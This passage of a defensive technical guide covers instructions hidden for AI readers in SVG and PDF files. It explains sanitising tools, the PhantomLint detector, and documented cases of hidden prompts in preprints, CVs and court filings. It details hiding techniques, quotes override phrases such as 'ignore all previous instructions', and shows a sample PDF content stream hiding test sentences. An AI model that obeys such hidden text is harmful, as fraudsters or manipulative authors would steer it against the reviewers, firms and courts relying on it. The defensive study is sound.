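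According to Acunetix's *dompurify improper neutralization of input during web page generation*, DOMPurify versions before 3.4.0 could keep a forbidden element if the app also used a function to decide which extra elements to allow. When the function approved an element, DOMPurify skipped the check against the forbidden list.

This pass removes the sentences about drawers 1, 3, 4 and 5, and leaves the three inside ordinary `text` elements. It also leaves `id` and `class` names, which can contain almost any characters, so a sentence with hyphens between the words could pass as a name. The developer could replace every name with a number, as long as the program also updates each reference to it.

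*Computing visibility.* To find the other three sentences, a program has to lay out the drawing as a browser would and compute the final position, size, colour and opacity of each piece of text. The values written on the element are not enough. Opacities multiply, so text at 0.1 inside a group at 0.1 ends up at 0.01. Sizes also multiply, so a font size of 12 inside a group scaled to one hundredth becomes 0.12 units. If the app then displays the 600-unit-wide invoice at 300 pixels, the letters have a nominal height of 0.06 pixels.

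The program must also check whether the text is outside the drawing area, covered by a later shape, hidden by a mask, or inside a container such as `defs` that browsers never draw directly. It must compare the text's colour with the background behind it, because white text is invisible on a white page but readable on a dark banner.

DOMPurify allows stylesheets by default, and they can hide text. The program should compute visibility before it deletes the stylesheet, or text that the stylesheet had hidden will look visible and pass the test. It should still delete the stylesheet afterwards, because comments in it can contain sentences too. Before computing visibility, the program should also remove the animation elements that DOMPurify keeps, because they could move text after the check.

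There is no natural threshold for "too small" or "too faint". A strict limit would discard the fine print and pale watermarks in real invoices, while a loose one would admit text that hardly anyone would notice. For payments, it may be better to send borderline drawings to a person than to loosen the limit until the false alarms stop.

*Passing only the visible text.* The program can then throw the source away and give the model just the strings that passed:

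```
Invoice 1047
Total due: 480.00 EUR
Quote the invoice number when you pay.
```

This closes the hiding places in names, attributes and stylesheets at once, including any the developer never thought of. It is another allowlist, applied to what the model reads, and it looks like the best of the three for invoices. Its accuracy still depends on the visibility calculation, since a mistake there can put hidden text on the list. The list will also include a false bank account if the supplier writes it in ordinary visible text.

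Extracting only the text from an SVG loses whatever the drawing expressed in shapes. A bar chart becomes a set of labels without bars, and a flow chart loses its arrows. Some drawing programs save letters as outlines, which leaves no text to extract, so the model receives nothing. Converting the drawing to an image keeps the shapes and the outlined letters, but it has limits too. An agent that edits drawings needs the source despite the risk, so its developer has to rely more on deleting parts of the file and restricting what the agent can do.

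All three options also remove useful text. Designers write titles, descriptions and accessibility labels for people who can't see the drawing, and `metadata` often records the author and licence. A chart's description may contain the only written statement of its main finding, which a blind user would want when asking an agent about the chart.

A partial solution is to keep two copies, one with descriptions for people and one without for the model. This preserves the descriptions for display but doesn't help the model answer the blind user's question. The application could instead pass the description to the model separately, labelled with its author, and disable the agent's ability to send or pay while it answers. A wrong description could still make the answer wrong, but it couldn't lead to a payment.

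### Thin evidence on hidden text in SVG

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often models act on hidden text in SVG source. Greshake and colleagues steered Bing Chat with web text that its users couldn't see. SVG source is also markup that a model reads as text, so there is little reason to expect SVG to be safe. But this analogy doesn't give a rate for any current model or show whether a sentence in `metadata` works better or worse than the same sentence in transparent letters.

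The closest recent test, published in cdot65's *Finding* (May 2026), examined a scanner rather than a model. The scanner was Prisma AIRS, a Palo Alto Networks product that inspects text on its way to and from AI systems. Its data-loss scanning looks for sensitive data such as card numbers. The product blocked an invented set of personal details sent as plain text but allowed the same details inside an SVG element.

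The tester then changed the markup around the details. The product still blocked them inside other XML, and inside an SVG element without the namespace, the standard address that identifies the markup as SVG. It let them through only in a drawing with both the element and the namespace, even when they were in large visible letters. The tester inferred that the product classifies such files as images and skips the text check. That fits the results, but it is an outsider's guess about how the software works.

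The tester also submitted four SVG files containing injected instructions or a script. The product blocked all four and let two harmless drawings through. The gap was therefore specific to data-loss scanning, which guards against an agent sending secrets out in a drawing. These results come from one person's report on one configuration on one day, with a handful of files. They don't show how well the scanner would stop someone who kept rewriting the instructions to get past it.

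A team can at least check what its own agent receives by sending the stapler invoice through its normal route and searching the text that reaches the model for drawer numbers. Each number found marks a place where a stranger could write to the model unseen. The team can do this without staging an attack or judging the model's behaviour, and can repeat it whenever it updates DOMPurify or changes a setting.

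## Removing scripts, actions and metadata from a PDF

DOMPurify cleans an SVG by walking through a single tree of markup. A PDF instead consists of numbered objects that refer to one another, sometimes in loops, and many of them never appear on the page. To clean the supplier's invoice, a program has to find every object that can run code or hold text, and every reference to it.

### From the trailer to the page

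*Processing Dangerous Paths* (Müller, Noss and colleagues, 2021) divides a PDF into a header with the version number, a body of objects, an index table for finding them, and a trailer. The trailer points to the root object, or catalog, and a viewer follows references from there.

Suppose the supplier's software adds some common extras to the invoice. The numbers in brackets are object numbers:

```
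trailer
├── Root: catalog (1)
│   ├── OpenAction: a script (6)
│   ├── Outlines: bookmarks (7)
│   ├── AcroForm: form fields (8)
│   ├── Metadata: XMP (9)
│   └── Pages (2)
│       └── Page (3)
│           ├── Contents: the three lines of the invoice (4)
│           ├── Resources: the font (5)
│           └── Annots: a link and a comment (10)
└── Info: title, author, producer (11)
```

A viewer needs only objects 1 to 5 to draw the three lines. The other six objects can contain content the accounts clerk never sees.

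### Actions and the events that start them

An action is an object that describes something for the viewer to do, such as going to a page. Müller and colleagues picked out eight of the 18 action types in the PDF specification as able to reach a file or an address. These actions can run JavaScript, start a program, open a web address or another PDF, send form values to a server, or import form data from a file.

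The catalog, a page, a form field or an annotation (an item on top of the page, such as a link or comment) can trigger any of these actions. Some actions need a click, but others start when the viewer opens, prints or closes the document. An action can also specify another action to run after it. Müller and colleagues describe a document that reads a file from the victim's disk and then sends the contents to the attacker's server.

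Researchers built 209 test files and opened them by hand in 28 PDF viewers, 26 of which were vulnerable to at least one attack. The viewers' makers have had more than five years to respond, so the count is weak evidence about current versions. But the attacks used legitimate PDF features, which a cleaner still has to handle.

### What a text extractor does with the extras

A text extractor is not a viewer, so it normally starts no actions. The scripts in the invoice matter when a person opens the file, or when a service opens it to make a preview. The text in the extras can reach the model much sooner:

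| Part of the PDF | What a text extractor usually does | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and other actions | ignores them | when a viewer or preview service opens the file |
| Links | returns the visible words, and sometimes the address | when a person or agent follows the address |
| Attachments | ignores them unless the developer asks for them | when a program or agent opens them |
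| Document information and XMP | mostly ignores both | when the application passes them to the model |
| Comments | varies | when the extractor includes them |
| Form values | often returns the ones shown on the page | as soon as the model reads the text |
| Bookmarks | returns them on request | when the application uses them as headings |
| Alternative and replacement text | varies | when the extractor includes it |

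The rows on scripts, attachments and metadata match OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet*, which reports one firm's experience with ten PDF parsers. The other rows depend more on the extractor and its settings.

Document information is a short list of fields such as title, author and producer (the software that made the PDF). XMP stores much the same information in XML. Alternative text describes a figure for people who can't see it. Replacement text gives the characters a program should read in place of part of the page, such as a decorative drawing that stands for a letter. Some extractors return the replacement text instead of the characters on the page, so whoever supplies the PDF could attach a different sentence to visible words.

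An agent that can run code can read parts of a PDF that the extractor doesn't return. If a user asks who made the invoice, the agent will probably read the metadata with a command-line tool, and whatever the supplier wrote there enters the model's context as a tool result. The stapler test also works for PDFs, with drawer numbers in the title, a comment, a bookmark, a form field and a figure description. The search for those numbers should include the agent's tool results.

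### Cleaning by deletion

pikepdf is a Python library for editing PDFs, with a set of functions for removing risky content. A developer can combine several of them:

```python
import pikepdf

cleaner = (
    pikepdf.sanitize.Sanitizer()
    .remove_javascript()
    .remove_external_access()
    .remove_attachments()
    .remove_multimedia()
)

with pikepdf.open("invoice.pdf") as pdf:
    cleaner.apply(pdf)
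    pdf.save("invoice-clean.pdf")
```

The library parses the file into objects, follows the references to places where actions can occur, and deletes any forbidden actions. When it saves the result, it leaves out objects that nothing refers to anymore. According to pikepdf's *Sanitizing PDFs*, the function for removing external access deletes a link's action but keeps its visible box or underline, so the invoice looks the same but clicking the link does nothing.

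According to pikepdf's *Sanitization* reference page, these functions leave page content and metadata in place and don't remove annotations or forms wholesale. In the example, they remove the script in object 6 but leave any text in the title, a comment or a form field. Apryse, which sells PDF software, documents a broader remover that also deletes metadata, form data, bookmarks, hidden layers and markup annotations.

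A PDF can store the same metadata in both its document information and its XMP, so removing it from one can leave a copy in the other. pikepdf's documentation recommends editing the two together through its metadata interface. The *v1.1.0* release notes for BentoPDF, a free tool, include a fix that made its metadata remover delete all the XMP as well. Images inside a PDF can also have their own metadata, which survives if the cleaner edits only the document's.

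For *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*, Adhatarao and Lauradoux (2021) collected 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries. They found sensitive information in 65% of the sanitised files. Some agencies had removed the metadata but left details in other objects, such as an image's original location on the author's disk, including a username. An attacker could put instructions for an AI agent in many of the same places, although the study itself is about information leaks.

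### What deletion can miss

A proper PDF parser decompresses objects and decodes names before comparing them, so it can find scripts that a crude search of the file's bytes for `/JavaScript` would miss. In many ordinary files, PDF software has compressed the objects, and the word doesn't appear in the compressed data. PDF also allows a character in a name to be written as a hash sign followed by its hexadecimal code, so `/Java#53cript` means the same as `/JavaScript`.

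A PDF can also contain content from earlier revisions, because a program can change the file by adding new objects and a new index at the end, leaving the old version intact. ExifTool, a popular metadata editor, does this, so an author's name it has "deleted" is still in the file. A cleaner should write a new file instead, as pikepdf normally does when saving. Even then, a deleted page remains in the saved file if a bookmark or link still points to it, according to pikepdf's v10 release notes.

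A parser also helps only if the cleaner checks every place that can hold an action. Before version 10.16, pikepdf's removers missed actions on some form fields, including fields that calculate a value but have no visible box. They also stopped following a chain of actions after 50 steps, so any script beyond that point survived. Version 10.16 cuts the chain at the limit, which also discards any harmless actions beyond it.

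XFA is an obsolete Adobe technology that stores a form's contents in a separate block of XML, which can include scripts. pikepdf removes JavaScript actions but keeps the XFA block, because removing it usually reduces the document to one page with an error message. For an inbox that receives invoices, rejecting XFA files altogether seems reasonable.

Attackers can target the cleaner itself because it opens untrusted files. In older versions of pikepdf, extracting an image with a stated size of 12,000 by 12,000 pixels but only one byte of data used about 300 MB of memory. Cleaning should therefore run in a separate process with time and memory limits.

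### CVE-2024-4367: code in a font

In 2024 the security firm Codean Labs found a way to run code from a PDF without using an action. The flaw was in PDF.js, the JavaScript PDF viewer that Firefox uses.

A font can include a matrix of six numbers that scale and position its character shapes. To draw the shapes quickly, PDF.js generated JavaScript and copied the six values into it. Mozilla's original bug report, *Arbitrary Javascript injection in PDF.js through FontMatrix*, explains that for certain Type 1 fonts the viewer took these values from the PDF without checking that they were numbers, so the text of any string among them became part of the generated code.

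According to Codean Labs' *CVE-2024-4367*, the code ran as soon as someone opened the file. NVD's *CVE-2024-4367* (2024) lists Firefox before version 126 among the affected programs. Many websites and Electron apps also used PDF.js for previews. In an app that ran the viewer inside its own page, the result would be cross-site scripting, and Lobe Chat is an example of how serious that can be in a desktop app. An April 2026 entry in the GCVE vulnerability database marks the flaw as exploited, although CISA had not yet added it to its own list of exploited flaws.

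pikepdf's script remover would have let this file through. The font belonged to the ordinary page content, and no object in the file had to contain a JavaScript action. Updating PDF.js fixed the flaw. Developers who couldn't update could turn off `isEvalSupported`, the setting that allowed the viewer to generate code in this way.

### Building a new file from permitted parts

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) replaces deletion with an allowlist. The program reads the original PDF and writes a new one from the parts that it understands and permits. For the invoice, it could work like this:

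1. *Read the page.* The program takes its size, drawing commands, font and images.
2. *Check each value.* Every drawing command has to be on a list, and every size has to be a number. The font matrix has to contain exactly six numbers.
3. *Write the new file.* The program creates its own catalog, page and index, then adds the checked parts.
4. *Leave the rest behind.* The script, bookmarks, comments, metadata and old revisions never enter the new file.

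The second step determines how much protection CDR provides. A tool that checked the font matrix would have blocked exploits of CVE-2024-4367, while one that copied fonts unchecked would have carried the exploit into the new file. Neither tool would catch a false bank account in the invoice's third line.

People have long done something similar with Ghostscript, a free document converter, by converting a PDF to the older PostScript format and back. Adhatarao and Lauradoux found that this removed a lot of hidden information, but that it was hard to tell what the conversion kept. That makes it a poor substitute for a tool with an explicit list.

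pikepdf's documentation suggests a more drastic rebuild with the program OCRmyPDF, which turns each page into an image and adds a new text layer by OCR. Scripts, attachments, form fields and the original text layer all disappear. The new text may contain reading errors, which matters when the text is an account number.

Rebuilding can also produce faulty files. The security company Glasswall sells software that rebuilds documents. Its *Release 16.9.0* (2026) fixed a problem that caused validation errors or repair prompts when some exported PDFs were opened in other programs. A viewer that repairs a damaged PDF has to guess at its structure, so the document a person sees may differ slightly from the one the rebuilding tool approved.

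### arXiv's check for TeX

Some systems read a PDF's metadata to decide how to treat the file. arXiv, a repository of research papers, generally requires authors who write in the typesetting system TeX to submit their TeX source, so it checks uploaded PDFs for signs that TeX made them. *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs, arXiv, and More* (Luo, Zhang and Zhong, 2026) reports that this check relied on metadata and font clues, and that an author could bypass it completely without changing how the pages looked. The paper also describes using altered fonts to make language models read the wrong text.

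In an earlier manuscript, *All Our TeX Source Are Not Belong to You*, Luo and Zhang explain how they worked out the rule. They took a PDF that arXiv accepted, changed individual fields and uploaded it again. arXiv rejected the file if the creator or producer field contained "tex", unless another "t" followed. This exception let through ordinary words like "texture", but also "ConTeXt", the name of a TeX-based system. The rule still caught "vertex" and "texas". The same letters in the title or author field had no effect. arXiv also rejected files with "CMR" in a particular font field. CMR is short for Computer Modern Roman, TeX's default typeface.

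Once the two researchers knew the clues, they could change them with a script of about 100 lines. They also built a prototype that rewrote TeX's drawing commands in the style of Typst, a newer typesetting program. This supports their claim that no check of the file can prove its origin, but not conclusively, because the prototype handled only text and could shift the spacing slightly.

arXiv replied in October 2025 that it didn't consider the finding a security risk, partly because people still moderate submissions. That seems fair for a repository that mainly wants source files. *All Our TeX Source Are Not Belong to You* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the manuscript, adds that arXiv's leadership objected to the researchers' own paper because LaTeX, a widely used form of TeX, had generated it.

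Anyone who can edit a PDF can change its metadata, so the metadata doesn't prove who wrote the file. This weakness is more serious when money is involved. For example, if an agent confirms a supplier's new bank account by checking that the PDF's author field names the supplier, a fraudster can pass the check by typing the supplier's name in that field.

OneOffTech suggests that a firm can verify its own documents by the identifiers its document system puts in them. This would catch accidental mix-ups, but anyone who has received one of those documents can copy its identifier into another file. The firm would be safer comparing the whole file with a stored copy or checking a digital signature.

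### Signatures, forms and accessibility

A digital signature covers the file's bytes as they were at signing, so a cleaner that rewrites them breaks the signature. The firm should check the signature on the original invoice, record the result somewhere the sender can't write, and only then make a clean copy for the agent. It also has to keep the original, because nobody can verify the signature from the copy. A successful check doesn't guarantee that the document is safe. *PDF Insecurity at NDSS 2021* (Mladenov, 2021) describes attacks that replaced content in signed PDFs, and a genuine supplier can sign a document that contains a harmful instruction.

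Forms often use JavaScript to check what people type, and removing it can break those checks. Deleting the whole form is worse because that also deletes the values. A cleaner can instead flatten the form, which draws the values onto the page as ordinary text and removes the fields. The agent can still read the values, but nobody can fill in the form afterwards.

Electronic invoice formats such as ZUGFeRD embed a copy of the invoice in the PDF as an XML file, so a cleaner that removes attachments deletes the version that software can read most reliably. The firm could extract the XML before cleaning the PDF and read only the fields it needs. It should also compare the total and account number in the XML with those on the page, because the PDF format doesn't ensure that they match.

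BentoPDF can remove a document's structure tree and tags, which record headings, reading order and figure descriptions. Screen readers depend on this information, so a blind employee may find the cleaned invoice much harder to use. Agents can benefit from it too. On one project with very long documents, OneOffTech used bookmarks and tags to find the relevant passages, which made the work about 50% faster and cut token use by roughly 70%. An agent reading a one-page invoice loses little without the tags, and the employee can open the original in an up-to-date viewer with scripts turned off.

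## Hidden instructions in research papers and CVs, and a tool that finds them

pikepdf's cleaning functions leave a page's drawing commands alone, because those commands contain the invoice itself. They can also contain a sentence in white letters. Researchers, job applicants and lawyers have all submitted documents with sentences like that, usually addressed to an AI system that might read the file on someone else's behalf.

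### Preprints that ask for a good review

In July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers on arXiv contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the known phrases and found 18. Ten of the papers contained instructions to give a positive review, three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained instructions for most of the review, including four strengths to praise and some trivial weaknesses to mention.

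Many of the instructions were word-for-word copies, so Lin suspects that the practice spread from author to author. He found no cases on four other preprint servers. But his count is a lower bound, because authors need the instruction only during review and can delete it before posting the paper publicly.

It isn't clear that these particular sentences helped anyone. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one widely copied version, which asked for a positive review with no negatives. The model mentioned negatives anyway, and rated the paper very highly even without the hidden text. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions made no difference when he explicitly asked for criticism. More carefully worded instructions can be more effective. *ChatGPT* (2025), a later paper on AI peer review, summarises further experiments from *Publish to Perish* in which crafted prompts reliably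 changed a review's tone. Lin also cites a study in which injected text raised scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned of the problem after they had chosen the papers for 2025. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers and reported the authors to the conference's board, but didn't reject the papers because the conference was about a week away. On its *Publication Ethics* page, ICML says that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review is misconduct, even though it had forbidden reviewers to use language models. The organisers compare this to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is at fault even if the reviewer isn't supposed to take one.

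### Hidden text that catches reviewers

In its statement, ICML accepts hidden text that is meant to detect AI-written reviews. Lin is unconvinced by people who defend the preprint authors on those grounds, because a real trap could use a neutral instruction, and all 18 papers contained instructions that benefited their authors. Murray found a preprint that fits this defence better, with an instruction for any AI reviewer to include the phrase "methodically considered" and change nothing else.

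A year later ICML set such a trap itself by putting hidden instructions in every submitted PDF (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and instructed a model to use both in its review. The list allows about 14 billion pairs. If a reviewer working without AI happened to use 50 of the phrases, the chance that the review contained the pair for that paper would still be only about one in 12 million.

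The organisers checked each match by hand. They identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 of those reviewers' own submissions. They think the method catches only careless use, in which someone gives the PDF to a model and pastes the answer into the review form.

ICML's preparations also provide some of the best evidence that recent models follow instructions a person can't see. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most of the models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But adding two phrases to a review is harmless, and a model that does it might still refuse to change a supplier's bank account.

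NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid prompts in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer noticed one after converting a PDF to a Word document. He blamed the authors and rejected their paper, then changed his mind when he found a prompt in a second paper. A scanner would have correctly flagged both papers, but someone reading its output could easily have blamed the authors too.

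The trap also fails if a reviewer's software strips hidden text before passing the paper to a model, because the telltale phrases will not appear in the model's answer.

### CVs and court filings

Applicants were hiding text in CVs before the preprint cases came to light. Schneier (2025) recalls in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* that in early 2023 the researcher Mark Riedl got Microsoft's Bing to treat him as an expert on time travel. Riedl did this by putting white text on his own web page. Later that year, news media reported that job applicants were hiding white text in their CVs to get past AI screening, and Greshake released a tool that adds hidden text to a PDF automatically.

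Murray used web searches to collect 65 CV files with hidden instructions. Nearly all of them contained instructions for the model to recommend the candidate, but one had an instruction to write a story about Shrek and Donkey.

Hidden text in a CV can also help an applicant without containing any instructions. Wermelinger (2025), an engineer at a PDF software company, points out in the talk *Invisible Ink* that it can add years of experience or a grander job title. A filter that looks for commands would not flag "Senior engineer, 2016 to 2024".

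In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers 84,200 reais (about $16,000) over white text in a petition. A BBC News Brasil report, carried in Correio Braziliense's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026), confirms the fine and quotes the text, which told an AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* adds that the court's AI system, Galileu, flagged and blocked the suspicious content, and that the judge ruled after a human check.

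The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the judge. According to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they said they had aimed the text at the other side's written defence. The wording partly supports this, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. The judge considered both targets possible. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* notes that the defendant never responded to the claim. The text therefore probably never reached a tool drafting a defence.

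As with the NeurIPS papers, finding the hidden text did not show who had put it there. One of the lawyers said she had no access to the case file before the ruling. The bar association suspended both lawyers but later lifted her suspension because a technical check had not confirmed that she touched the file, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*.

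People found some of the other cases less systematically. In May 2026, a court in São Paulo noticed hidden text in a petition that a lawyer had filed in 2025. In Minas Gerais, a bank's lawyers found hidden text on all 20 pages of the other side's appeal. A US court noticed odd white space in two filings, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Tom's Hardware describes what is probably the same case and says that the plaintiff, who isn't a lawyer, now has to file on paper. Filing on paper is quite a good way to remove hidden text, because a scan contains only what the printer put on the page.

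The Minas Gerais court suggested that its staff add a sentence to their requests telling the model not to obey commands that the parties had inserted. This takes little effort, but it relies on the model giving that sentence more weight than the inserted commands. Dierle Nunes, a law professor who had warned of such attacks in 2025, argues for filtering and checking the documents before an AI system processes them.

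### How text disappears from a PDF page

The stapler test from the SVG section also works on page content. A developer can add these commands to the invoice's content stream with a PDF library, which will correct the stream's length:

```
BT
/F1 12 Tf
1 1 1 rg                          % white letters
40 600 Td
(The stapler is in drawer 1.) Tj
0 0 0 rg
3 Tr                              % rendering mode 3
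0 -20 Td
(The stapler is in drawer 2.) Tj
0 Tr
/F1 0.1 Tf                        % a tenth of a point
0 -20 Td
(The stapler is in drawer 3.) Tj
/F1 12 Tf
-900 0 Td                         % left of the page
(The stapler is in drawer 4.) Tj
ET
```

Someone who opens the file sees the original three lines and perhaps a speck, but all four stapler sentences are in the stream.

A PDF's text rendering mode sets whether the viewer fills the letters, outlines them, or both. In mode 3 the viewer does neither, so the letters are invisible but still take up space and can be selected. A PDF can also hide text by setting its opacity to zero, covering it with a picture, or restricting drawing to a clipping area of no size. Another method is to put the text in a layer, called an optional content group, and switch the layer off.

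A checking program can have a rule for each method, but harmless documents have the same features:

| How the text disappears | What a rule has to check | Harmless text it may also match |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the background | text colour against whatever lies behind it | few cases, if the program gets the background right |
| Rendering mode 3 | the mode in force when the text is drawn | the searchable text layer of a scanned page |
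| Zero opacity | the opacity values for filling and outlining | some OCR layers and watermarks |
| Tiny size | the final size after all scaling | fine print |
| Object on top | opaque objects drawn later in the same place | a caption that a badly placed picture covers |
| Clipping | whether the text lies inside the clipping area | words that overflow a text box |
| Disabled layer | the layer's visibility setting | a second language, or notes for printing |
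| Off the page | text position against the visible page area | printers' marks and job details |

The rule for mode 3 (invisible) text is the most dangerous one to apply automatically. A scanned invoice is an image of a page, and the invisible OCR layer over it may be the only text in the file. In that case, a cleaner that deletes all mode 3 text would leave the agent with no text to extract.

Murray says the most common way to hide a prompt is to make the text the same colour as its background. A simple check for white text finds many such cases, but it ignores the background colour, which matters as much in these documents as in an SVG.

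PDF parsers differ in how much of this hidden text they return. OneOffTech put several of these tricks in a single PDF and ran it through ten parsers. Most of the open-source ones returned the hidden text. Some of the cloud services didn't, probably because they turn the page into an image and use OCR. One parser, LiteParse, lets developers set a minimum font size.

Two common tools, pdftotext and the Python library PyMuPDF, ignore text in disabled layers by default. Murray also had to enlarge the page area to make PyMuPDF handle off-page text. Skipping such text protects an agent that uses the same extractor, but not one like ChatGPT, which could read both kinds. Murray's evidence about ChatGPT is one saved conversation from August 2025, and OpenAI may have changed its PDF processing since.

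A PDF can hide a message even when every letter is visible, because it can place letters one at a time, in any order. The page might show "parrot" while the file stores "raptor". In Wermelinger's example, a line looks like ordinary CV prose, but its letters in stored order begin with a request to suggest the candidate. None of the rules in the table would find it. An extractor that sorts letters by their position on the page would return the harmless text.

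### How PhantomLint compares the text with the page

All of these methods produce a difference between the stored text and the visible page. PhantomLint, Murray's open-source tool for PDF and HTML files, looks for that difference without needing to know how someone created it. For a PDF it works like this:

1. *Expose everything.* The tool removes each page's CropBox (the area that viewers display), enlarges the MediaBox and turns on every layer, so that PyMuPDF returns as much text as possible.
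2. *Find suspicious phrases.* It divides the text into blocks and searches each one for wording similar to ten stock phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" or "this candidate is well qualified". A small language model makes the comparison by turning each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. *Render the region.* If a block contains something suspicious, the tool draws the smallest part of the page that contains the block.
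4. *Run OCR.* The program Tesseract reads the words in that image.
5. *Compare.* The tool lists the words that are in the stored text but missing from the OCR result. It raises an alarm if any of them belong to the suspicious phrase.

Suppose a CV has "Ignore all previous instructions" in white letters under the applicant's address. The phrase matches the list, so PhantomLint draws that strip of the page. Tesseract finds only the address or nothing, so PhantomLint reports the four missing words. If the sentence were in black, Tesseract would read it and PhantomLint would not report it.

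The region has to be small because the tool compares words. Murray's own paper quotes many prompts in visible text. If one of its pages also had a hidden prompt and the tool read the whole page at once, the visible quotations could supply the words that the tool should have found missing.

OCR layers on scanned pages cause less trouble for this comparison than for a rule that flags mode 3 (invisible) text. The layer is invisible, but its words match those in the scanned image. If someone adds an instruction to the layer, the comparison can detect it because its words don't appear in the image. Lin recommends the same test for journals' submission systems.

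### OCR that sees too well

During development, Murray found that Tesseract could read text in the colour `#fefefe` on a white page. On a scale from 0 to 255, this colour has red, green and blue values of 254, while white has 255 for each, so nobody would notice the letters.

This is a serious failure for PhantomLint because, if OCR reads the faint letters, the words appear in both versions and the tool treats the instruction as visible. To prevent this, Murray applies a Gaussian blur to low-contrast parts of the image before running OCR. The blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which smears barely visible letters into the background.

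The comparison therefore works best when the OCR detects about as much text as a person would. The tool misses hidden text if the OCR picks up text that people can't see, and it raises false alarms if the OCR fails to read text that people can. The blur deliberately makes Tesseract less sensitive, but it could also erase pale grey print that a patient reader could make out. The balance looks reasonable in Murray's published tests, but they don't include a series of documents with gradually fainter text, which would show where the limit lies.

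The same problem affects a firm that gives its agent page images instead of text. Letters one step off white remain in the image unless compression destroys them, and software may be able to read them even when a person can't. A technical note from Brazil's National Justice Council (CNJ, 2026) lists images sent for OCR among the places where a hostile instruction can travel.

### Perfect detection on a convenient sample

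Murray tested PhantomLint on three sets of files:

| Files | Hidden prompts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 26 synthetic documents, 16 PDF and 10 HTML | all 26 | not applicable |
| 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025 | none found | 3 |
| 119 real documents, 113 of them with hidden prompts | all 113 | 0 |

The synthetic set had at least one document for each hiding method, including one with an altered font that drew every character as a blank. The result supports the claim that the comparison doesn't depend on the hiding method. But each document contained a stock prompt, which was easy for the phrase search to find.

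In the ICML set, OCR errors caused all three alarms. Two involved letters from outside the English alphabet, and one involved very small print. Three alarms in 3,257 papers is a rate of about 0.092%, although with so few alarms the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.27%. That is low enough to check each alarm by hand. The rate may not apply to other kinds of documents, because the tool runs OCR only when it finds something like one of the ten phrases, and machine-learning papers seldom contain them. A recruiter's files are full of sentences about well-qualified candidates, so the tool would run OCR more often and have more chances to be wrong.

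ICML's organisers had reported a handful of hidden prompts among the accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in the public copies. The authors may have deleted the prompts before publication, as Lin suspects other authors did, or the tool may have missed them. The organisers didn't name the papers in their statement, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

The result on real documents looks the most impressive but deserves the most caution, because Murray in effect collected the documents by their wording and then tested a tool that starts from similar wording. He began with the preprints from Lin's list that were still online and found most of the rest by searching Google for phrases such as "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS", "recommend hiring this candidate" and "well qualified candidate". PhantomLint's own list contains the first of these phrases word for word and a close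 variant of the third.

The sample of 113 files is less varied than it looks. Some of the documents contain the default text of Greshake's tool, and the 42 preprint files with hidden prompts probably include PDF and HTML versions of the same papers. A search could find hidden text only if Google had extracted it, so the sample would miss any method that defeats Google's extractor. Murray counted a detection as successful if the tool reported any part of the hidden prompt. That is fair for a tool that only raises an alarm, but a tool that deletes what it finds would need to find the whole prompt.

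The evidence for comparing text with OCR is better than the evidence for the phrase list. The tool flagged none of the six real documents with visible prompts, so the comparison distinguished visible from hidden text in the few cases that required it. Nobody seems to have tested the list against people who knew about it. The language model should recognise a light paraphrase, but the Brazilian instruction to contest a petition superficially is in Portuguese and resembles nothing on the list. Wermelinger's hidden job titles aren't instructions. *CrackedPDFs*, a later test of detectors on 29,322 PDFs, covers far more variation.

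### Comparing every word

PhantomLint would probably ignore both the stapler sentences in the invoice and a hidden notice about a new bank account, because neither resembles a request for a good review. The developer could add phrases about bank details, but a fraudster can always word the notice differently.

For invoices, it may be better to drop the phrase search and compare all the text. Any words that extraction returns but OCR doesn't would then raise an alarm, whatever they mean. Most invoices are short and use ordinary fonts, so OCR should make fewer errors than it does on a scientific paper full of formulas. It would still make some, and every misread digit would count as a missing word. The firm could ignore isolated differences and send a file to a person when several consecutive words are missing or any difference is near an account number.

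PhantomLint is also slow. On a 2021 laptop, it took an average of 68.25 seconds per ICML paper, or about 62 hours for the whole set, even though it ran OCR only on suspicious regions. The 119 real documents, mostly short, still took an average of 43.75 seconds each. At that speed, 100 invoices would take over an hour, which is tolerable overnight but not while a user waits for an answer. The peer-review paper *ChatGPT* raises the same concern about large-scale use. PhantomLint is a prototype, and a version designed for an inbox could presumably be much faster.

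PhantomLint only raises alarms, so the firm still has to decide what the agent should read. The firm could give the model only the OCR text, which leaves out nearly everything invisible, but OCR may misread a total. Another option, described by Wermelinger, is to remove any content that has no visual effect. A program can delete one piece of text, draw the page again and compare the two images. If they match, the text was invisible and can stay deleted.

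This approach keeps the stored characters, so it can't misread an account number. Wermelinger rates it as slow and expensive to build, though less so than rendering with OCR. It also needs a threshold for how much the image may change, because deleting `#fefefe` letters from a white page still changes the colour by one step. Scanned invoices need separate handling, because their OCR layer is invisible and the program would delete all of it.

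## CrackedPDFs: a test of detectors on 29,322 PDFs

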